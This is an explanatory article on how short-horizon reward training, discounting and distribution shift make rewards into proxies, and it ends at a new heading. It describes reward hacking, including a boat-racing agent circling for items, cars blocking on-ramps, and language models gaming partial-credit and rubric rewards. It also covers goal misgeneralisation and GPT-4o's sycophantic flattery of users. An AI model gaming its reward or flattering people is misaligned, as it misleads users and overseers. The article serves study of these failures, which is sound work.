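# Short-horizon reward training and failure when the environment changes

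## What are a short training horizon and a distribution shift?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, the action or its result receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and robots, and it is now a standard stage in building the large language models behind chatbots.

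A system can score well in reward training and still fail later. One possible cause is a short training horizon, which means that training credits each action only with rewards that arrive soon after it and ignores later harm. Another is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations the system encountered in training and those it encounters in use. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people use the word "horizon" for several different quantities.

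### Learning from reward

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that chooses an action based on the reading. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, it settles into a sensible rule, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

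For anything harder than a thermostat the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The system runs through an episode, which is one stretch of activity with a beginning and an end: a game, a day of heating, a reply to a question. The training algorithm then adds up the rewards that followed each action and shifts the parameters slightly, so that actions with good totals become more probable. This is a gradient update. In the simplest algorithm of the family, REINFORCE, the direction of the update is the average over episodes of

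Σ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ) · Gₜ

where π(Aₜ | Sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action Aₜ in the situation Sₜ, ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and Gₜ is the total of the rewards that came afterwards. Policy selection means the whole process, repeated over many updates, by which training strengthens the behaviours that earned more and weakens the others. The formula has no term for why an action earned what it did.

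The reward also has no term for the designers' intended goal, which might be to keep the people in the house comfortable at a reasonable price. It is only a number that somebody found a way to compute. A quantity that tracks the intended goal in some situations but not in others is called a proxy.

### How far the credit reaches

The total Gₜ, known as the return, usually gives later rewards less weight:

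Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward one step later counts. Value is the return that a policy can expect from a given situation, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value among the practical pitfalls of the field. The distinction matters here because two training runs with the same rewards can push the policy in different directions if γ differs.

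With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ). A common rule of thumb therefore puts the effective horizon at about 1/(1−γ) steps. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes this horizon as a range "far beyond which rewards are neglected". *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives a stricter measure, the number of steps after which at most half of the total weight is left. The table shows both measures for some common settings.

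| γ | 1/(1−γ), in steps | Steps until half the weight is gone | Weight of a reward 100 steps later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

The weight on rewards falls gradually with delay, and there is no cutoff at the horizon. In every row, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond 1/(1−γ) steps, and a large enough late penalty can still affect the choice. But at γ = 0.95, a penalty 100 steps away has to be about 170 times as large as an immediate gain to outweigh it.

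Suppose the thermostat makes a decision every five minutes. With γ = 0.99, its effective horizon is a little over eight hours, which is long enough to learn to keep a room warm. Now suppose the reward also includes the heating bill, as a large negative number at the end of the month. A decision on the first day comes more than 8,000 steps before the bill, so discounting gives the bill effectively zero weight in that decision. Each reward is correct, but the discounted sum that training maximises effectively leaves out the bill, so it is only a proxy for the full objective.

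At γ = 0, training is myopic, meaning that it credits each action only with its immediate reward. In a room at 60°F, turning the heater on and leaving it off both earn no reward in the next five minutes, so a myopic thermostat gets no training signal to start heating. A short horizon can therefore make a system fail at its basic task as well as cause hidden harm.

A somewhat longer horizon does not always help either. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example, a fork whose right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor γ, the branch's return is 50γ − 50γ². The best policy goes left when γ is very small, because the gain hardly counts, and when γ is near 1, because the gain and the loss nearly cancel. For values in between, the gain counts for enough more than the later loss that the best policy goes right. Lengthening a very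 short horizon can therefore lead the policy into a loss it would otherwise have avoided.

Designers may accept a γ below 1 because the undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite in a task that never ends, and because the choice of γ affects how stable the learning is.

### Reward models and human feedback

No sensor measures whether an answer to a question is good, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a second model to score answers. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions, collect pairs of answers, and ask people which of the two they prefer. They then train a reward model, itself usually a language model, to give the preferred answer the higher score (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Finally, they train the original model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly, commonly with a penalty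 for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert calls the reward model's signal "at best a proxy objective". He reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods ChatGPT inherited, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage.

The discount factor, γ, is a poor guide to the horizon in language model training. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, which gives every word full credit for rewards later in the episode. But the episode is usually one response with a single reward at its end, so no word gets credit or blame for what happens to the user the next day. Setting γ below 1 would mostly change the length of the answers. At γ = 0.999, the reward at the end of a 1,000-token response (a token is a word or a piece of one) would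 count for only 37% at the first token, which favours brevity.

### Four things called "horizon"

The **training horizon**, in the strict sense, is how long after an action a reward can arrive and still be credited to that action in training. The discount factor γ and the end of the episode both limit this horizon, and the shorter limit applies.

**How soon somebody judges the outcome** is a separate matter. A rater who compares two pieces of financial advice judges them after reading them, years before anyone could know which was better. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their case for reward models partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This assumption is plausible for a finished backflip but weaker when the outcome has not happened yet, because the rater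 is then evaluating a forecast. A delayed harm affects training only if somebody measures it and the training method attributes it to the action that caused it.

**How far ahead the trained policy plans** describes how the policy chooses actions, whatever γ its developers used in training. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, constructs an environment to isolate this. The agent looks k steps ahead and comes to a series of forks, each with a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives a reward for the first k steps, and on the next step only the good path does. A step-by-step score that slightly favours the decoy breaks the tie, so the agent goes wrong at every fork. With 100 steps and a lookahead of nine, it meets nine forks and misses nine rewards. Conversely, the rule "on below 70, off above" involves no planning but could still be the product of training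 with a very long horizon. The definitions don't settle whether training with a short horizon produces a policy that plans only a short way, so this has to be tested by experiment.

**How long the system runs in use** is another separate quantity. Developers may train a thermostat on one-day episodes and then use it for ten years, or train a chatbot on single replies and then release it into conversations of 200 turns. If the later days or turns are unlike anything in training, that is a distribution shift, and using a larger γ within the same short episodes would not remove it.

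These numbers differed widely in OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) converts the discount factor γ into game time by dividing the length of a step, 0.133 seconds, by 1−γ. This gives the base agent a training horizon of about 180 seconds, while games could last tens of thousands of steps. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives γ as about 0.999841, or 14 minutes by the same formula, for games that averaged 40 minutes and sometimes ran to an hour. That training horizon is several hundred times longer than the 2.1 seconds over which, according to the same paper, each update traced errors back through the network's memory.

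### Three ways to fail

A smarter version of the thermostat, a heating controller for a whole house, can leave its owners cold for three quite different reasons.

In the simplest case, the reward was already wrong during training. Suppose the sensor that determines the reward hangs directly above the radiator. Short bursts of heat keep the sensor at 70°F and earn full reward, while the family on the sofa sits at 60°F. Nothing about the house has changed since training, and checking the temperature at the sofa would have revealed the problem on the first day. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. In a classic real example, retold by Yang and colleagues, an agent in a boat-racing game earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never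 finished the race. The reward used to train a language model can also differ from what its developers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines a true reward, which developers have no access to, and a proxy, which they maximise instead.

With the sensors moved to the right places, the controller is now rewarded for the temperature of whichever room people are in. Throughout the training winter the family sits in the living room, so "heat the occupied room" and "heat the living room" earn the same reward, and the controller happens to learn the latter. When the family moves to the study in spring, the controller still keeps the empty living room at a perfect 70°F. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy keeps its skills after a distribution shift but uses them to pursue something other than the intended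 goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced it with a video-game agent that had always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

The controller may also lose its skill. The family stays in the living room, but a builder replaces the radiators with underfloor heating that takes two hours to respond. The controller switches the heat on and off as it did before, so the room climbs to 80°F and then falls to 60°F. It no longer heats any room well. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalisation. They think it is the less worrying of the two failures that follow a shift, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad states.

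A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal are harder to tell apart than these stories suggest. If the designers had rewarded only the temperature of the living room, every reward in training would have been the same, and so would the behaviour in spring. But this reward would have stayed high while the family shivered in the study, so the fault would have been in the reward, and only the shift would have exposed it. Computing the training reward in the new situation helps distinguish the two. The policy learned the wrong goal if that reward is low while the behaviour is still competent, and the reward was wrong if it is high while people are unhappy.

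### Separate causes, alone or together

The unpaid heating bill does not require a distribution shift, because the house and the winter are the same as in training, and training never counted the cost. The study could be cold even without a short horizon, since a controller with γ = 1 could have learned to heat the living room just as easily.

A short training horizon and a distribution shift can also combine to cause a failure. Suppose the controller trained with its eight-hour horizon while energy was nearly free. Leaving out the monthly bill did no harm then because the bill was trivial. If the price later rises tenfold, the controller's energy use becomes expensive, because the short horizon gave it no reason to learn to save energy. Training on the full month's return at a range of energy prices might have prevented this.

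So it matters which of the two a study varies. The Dota researchers took a skilled agent and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate rose, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons they tried in that comparison, 6 to 12 minutes. Because the game stayed the same, this is evidence about the horizon only. The coin experiment moved the coin without changing the trained agent, so it is evidence about a shift and not about γ. To learn how the two interact, an experimenter would have to train policies with short and long horizons and test each in both the old environment and a new one.

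## How does ignoring later consequences turn a reward into a proxy?

The thermostat's heating bill went uncounted because it came too late. A smaller example shows when a delayed cost starts to matter. An agent can accept an offer that pays +1 now and costs 0.3 in each of the next five steps, or decline it and get 0. Without discounting, accepting is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent should decline. With a discount factor of γ, the return from accepting is

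1 − 0.3(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)

| γ | Return from accepting | Best choice at this γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | accept |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | accept |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | accept |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | decline |
| 1 | −0.50 | decline |

The agent's choice changes just below γ = 0.87. At γ = 0.8, the rule of thumb 1/(1−γ) gives an effective horizon of five steps. All the penalties arrive within that horizon, but the agent still accepts because discounting reduces their total from 1.5 to 0.81.

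As with the heating bill, every reward here is accurate and the discounted sum is the proxy.

Suppose the same offer comes at every step and a myopic agent always accepts. Its rewards are 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and then −0.5 forever. The running total peaks at 2.2 after four steps and returns to zero after nine, so it is still positive in a test that stops after eight steps. Myopic training won't correct the policy even once the rewards turn negative, because the penalties from earlier acceptances arrive whatever the agent does next. Accepting therefore still gives exactly 1 more immediate reward than declining.

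### When a short horizon does no harm

If the agent lost the whole 1.5 immediately, the immediate reward for accepting would be −0.5 and even a myopic agent would decline. More generally, let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. If the immediate reward equals Q\*(s, a), choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal by definition. A short horizon is also harmless if all the available actions lead to the same future.

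The difficulty is knowing Q\*. An overseer's approval of each action could serve as a reward that includes long-run value, but it can be no more accurate than the overseer's forecast.

A related result concerns reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which additions are safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which can be any function of the situation s, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

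F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem guarantees that the same policies are optimal with and without the addition. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting situation (in a task that ends, the final potential has to be zero). Every policy's return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves.

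In the example with γ = 1, let the potential be the negative of the payments still owed: −1.5 after acceptance, −1.2 after the first payment, and so on up to 0. Accepting then earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 immediately, and each later step earns −0.3 + 0.3 = 0. The total is still −0.5, but it all arrives in the first step, so a myopic agent declines too.

The theorem covers only agents that use the same γ as the formula, so it doesn't guarantee that the myopic agent, which uses γ = 0, will choose well. The myopic agent does well here only because the potential is exactly right. Suppose the designer underestimates the debt and sets the potential after acceptance at −0.6. An agent with γ = 1 still declines, because it gets 0.4 now and −0.9 later, for a total of −0.5. The myopic agent accepts because it counts only the 0.4.

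Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates are based on the potential. The shaping gives the learner a head start without changing its goal.

Bonuses that are not potential-based can change the goal, and Ng and colleagues trace well-known "bugs" in shaping to them. In a failure from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus again and again. With a potential-based bonus and γ = 1, the agent would have lost as much reward riding away from the destination as it gained riding towards it.

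Developers of language models can run into the same problem with partial credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions by searching. The reward gave separate points for searching a lot, producing citations and using the right format. The training reward was about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model could earn those points regardless of its answer, so the shaping theorem does not rule out this failure.

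### Short look-ahead and the learning rate

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, measured the harm done by a short horizon in a related problem, choosing a neural network's learning rate. The learning rate sets the size of each training update. Meta-optimisation automates the choice by running training for some number of steps, checking the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) and adjusting the learning rate to lower it. This takes a lot of computation, so the look-ahead is often only hundreds of steps, even when the real training run will be far longer.

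Training a neural network is like descending a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Because each update uses a small random batch of data, the network bounces between the walls. Cutting the learning rate dampens the bouncing and immediately lowers the loss, but it slows progress along the floor, where most of the long-run improvement lies. Judging the learning rate by the loss only a few steps later therefore favours cutting it too early.

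Wu and his co-authors first tested this on a mathematical toy problem with 1,000 dimensions. They compared a long-horizon schedule, which minimised the loss at step 250, with a greedy schedule, which minimised it one step ahead. The final loss was 4.25 for the long-horizon schedule, 42.19 for the best fixed setting and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. The long-horizon schedule kept its learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and at first it hardly reduced the loss in the steep directions.

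They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using schedules chosen with look-aheads of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the 100-step look-ahead as with the full one. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the 100-step network was still severely undertrained.

A short look-ahead isn't always harmful in this setting either. The greedy schedule is optimal in the toy problem if there is no noise or, without momentum, if the valley is equally steep in every direction. But leaving the noise out of the look-ahead doesn't help. Using a single batch for a whole five-step look-ahead led the method to choose learning rates so large that training became unstable.

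In early trials, Wu and colleagues noticed that a poorly run meta-optimiser sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well. They warn against relying on this, because a better meta-optimiser would give worse results. Better optimisation would also give worse results with any other proxy that departs from the goal at its maximum.

These experiments used small networks and tuned a training procedure, so they don't show how a policy trained by reinforcement learning behaves. But the mechanism is the same as in the offer example, where an immediate gain comes with a larger loss beyond the horizon.

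### When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

Wu's look-aheads measured their short-term objective accurately, and the trouble came from later consequences. But an agent's forecast of those consequences is often unreliable. Suppose one action pays 1 now and has no later effects, while the alternative pays 0. If the agent's estimate of the later effects has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, it will choose wrongly about 31% of the time when it counts the estimate and never when it ignores it.

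Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguish γ_eval, the discount factor used to evaluate the agent's policy, from γ, the discount factor the agent plans with. The agent estimates a model of the environment from limited data, finds the best policy for that model using γ, and is then evaluated in the real environment using γ_eval.

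The proposed explanation is overfitting. For a fixed reward function, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0 (barring ties), whatever the environment does next. As γ rises, the set of policies that could be optimal for some environment keeps all its members and eventually contains at least A^(S−2) policies for S situations and A actions. With 10 situations and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies that could be optimal, the more likely it is that one looks best only because of chance patterns in the data.

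With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) · R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2SA|Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times each action was observed in each situation, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The part before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring the future, which is zero when γ = γ_eval. The rest is the loss from an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data but grows steeply with γ, since 1/(1 − γ)² is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

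The bound is loose. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the term for ignoring the future is 98 R_max by itself, while no policy can earn more than 100 R_max, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. For each environment and dataset size, they generated 1,000 datasets, with sizes ranging from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. With γ_eval fixed at 0.99, the best planning γ averaged well below 0.99 at every dataset size and rose as the data increased.

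The same pattern appeared in a search problem in which the agent had an accurate simulator but could do only a limited number of simulated runs. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, but an intermediate search depth below 20 always gave the highest reward. The best depth increased as the number of simulated runs went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

So Wu's result and Jiang's don't conflict. A shorter horizon discards both true and false information about later consequences, and whether this helps depends on how much of each it discards. I think Jiang's random environments are probably a mild test for short horizons. Each action can lead to any of five of the ten situations, so the effects of a single choice fade quickly and leave little room for a large delayed harm. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies properties of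 the rewards and of the environment that limit the damage from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

One horizon may not suit every situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimates how far the model's errors accumulate around each situation and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. In Jiang's work, choosing γ by testing each candidate on held-out data came close to the best fixed value at every dataset size.

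### A distribution shift that training itself causes

A designer usually picks a proxy because it tracks the goal in the behaviour seen so far. Training then changes the behaviour, and the policy moves into situations where nobody has checked the proxy. This is a distribution shift, even though the outside world has stayed the same.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition. Let π₀ be a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy, and J(π, R) the normalised expected discounted reward of policy π. The proxy is *r*-correlated if, over the situations and actions that π₀ visits,

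E[ (R̃ − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ_R̃ × (R − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ] = r > 0

where the σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did: J(π, R) < J(π₀, R).

This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of reward hacking. If it didn't require a correlation, simply maximising −R would count as reward hacking, although −R was never a plausible proxy for the true reward R. Without the base policy as a threshold, it would be unclear how bad a result has to be to count. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues avoided the threshold problem but was so strict that only a rescaled version of the true reward could count as unhackable.

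Their traffic example shows how the correlation breaks. A few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When humans drive, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But policies trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so their driving gave no sign that the proxy would fail this way.

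A three-answer example makes it possible to watch the correlation disappear. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, and training shifts the probabilities to

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/λ)

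where r(z) is the proxy reward of answer z, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose the spurious score is 0 for the two common answers and 1 for the rare one. The table follows by arithmetic.

| Optimisation | Probability of the worst answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Correlation of proxy and quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
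| λ = 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | −0.75 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | −1.00 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, but true quality rises and then falls. This follows from the formula, in which true quality changes with 1/λ at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy under the current policy. Optimisation therefore helps as long as the two are positively correlated under that policy, and a high correlation at the start is little guide to how long that will last. By Laidlaw's definition, only the last row is reward hacking, since at λ = 0.05 the model is past its peak but still better than at the start.

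In the short-horizon case, "quality" is the long-run total and the proxy is the reward that arrives within the horizon. The rare third answer corresponds to the offer with deferred costs. If the starting policy seldom accepts such offers, short-term reward and long-run value can look closely related in its data.

### Keeping the policy close to where the proxy works

A natural remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations:

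true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy (how often it visits each combination of situation and action) has moved from the base policy's. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 25, the bound guarantees true improvement only when the proxy improves by more than 3 standard deviations. If χ² = 1, that threshold falls to 0.6 standard deviations.

They tested such penalties in five environments. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause, the glucose proxy gives more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health, and the watering robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

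| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was worse than doing nothing in every environment. With the best penalty strength tried, it was better than the base policy in every environment, although in the pandemic simulation it recovered only about a fifth of the possible gain. A real designer has no access to the true reward, so they couldn't use it to choose the penalty strength.

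The type of penalty also matters, because small changes in action can add up over a long horizon. Standard RLHF uses a penalty to limit how much the policy's choice of action differs from the base policy's in each situation. This did not help in the glucose simulation, because slightly smaller doses of insulin, repeated over time, took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the situations that the two policies reach worked much better.

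Laidlaw and colleagues treat each chatbot reply as a single action with γ = 0, which makes the two kinds of penalty equivalent. This leaves out later effects, which matter in the case of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that became sycophantic after a 2025 update. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as developers train language models over many turns or with tools.

### The overoptimisation curve

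Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the "gold" standard of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

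They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each had moved the policy by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

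reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, the first peaking at d = α/2β and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance, though this may depend on the settings used.

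Simple noise can't explain the downturn. If the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy still raises the expected true reward. With equal variances, on average, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues think the downturn comes mainly from extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps favouring length beyond the point where it helps. Training new reward models on fresh feedback should therefore postpone the downturn. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final score.

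The experiment is limited because its gold standard is itself a model. It measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but does not measure any gap between the labels and what people want, including harms that raters cannot see yet. The models are also old, from the GPT-3 series. Later work has kept the main finding but revised some of the others.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. On a summarisation task, quality as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell with all three methods. Runs that allowed more drift from the starting model often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Models with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than models with 1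 billion, and one method showed little or no decline at the larger size.

Rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for grading an answer, have the same weakness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run in which the proxy and an independent gold score rose together until about step 240. The gold score then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most about

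σ√(2 · min{K, ln(pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further drift cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation. More data helps very slowly: to double a gain that is limited by data, the logarithm has to quadruple, which means going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a trillion. The theory assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, which is unrealistic, but the predicted shape fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well, with R² between 97% and 99%.

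Researchers disagree about how inevitable the downturn is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes optimisation as systematically forcing the policy into the proxy's blind spots. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) objects that an imperfect proxy need not produce a rise and fall. A proxy that overstates the value of every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so using it to choose the best of n answers does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues that finds other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. I think the objection is right because, as the covariance in the three-answer example shows, the outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that training is about to make more common.

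An early decline occurs in practice. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked the correlation between proxy and true reward while training a legal reasoning model, and found it near zero and frequently negative. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test set had dropped by 43 percentage points.

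## What happens when chatbots are trained on immediate approval?

People usually judge a chatbot's reply as soon as they have read it. If developers use their approval as a reward, training favours replies that please people at that moment, whether or not the advice turns out well. One common result is sycophancy, or flattering people or agreeing with them when the facts don't justify it. The best-known case happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

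### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched how people used it over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

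In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A later, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI combines several reward signals, each with its own weight, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

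An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the candid answer has a combined score of 0.85 and the flattering one 0.72. At 50%, the candid answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80. Training now favors the flattering answer, even though neither signal scores the answers differently than before.

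OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the good results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

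The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will probably earn one in the test too, so the test was prone to miss much the same problems as the reward.

The thumbs signal's contribution is less clear. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Neither post reports a test that removed one change at a time from the combined update, so the posts can't show which change caused the problem.

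Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the users or their questions changed between testing and release. Some of the harm was delayed, for example when somebody acted on impulsive advice, and users gave a thumbs-up too early to reflect it. But the flattery appeared in individual replies, so OpenAI could have caught it before release with a test for sycophancy, without tracking later harm.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

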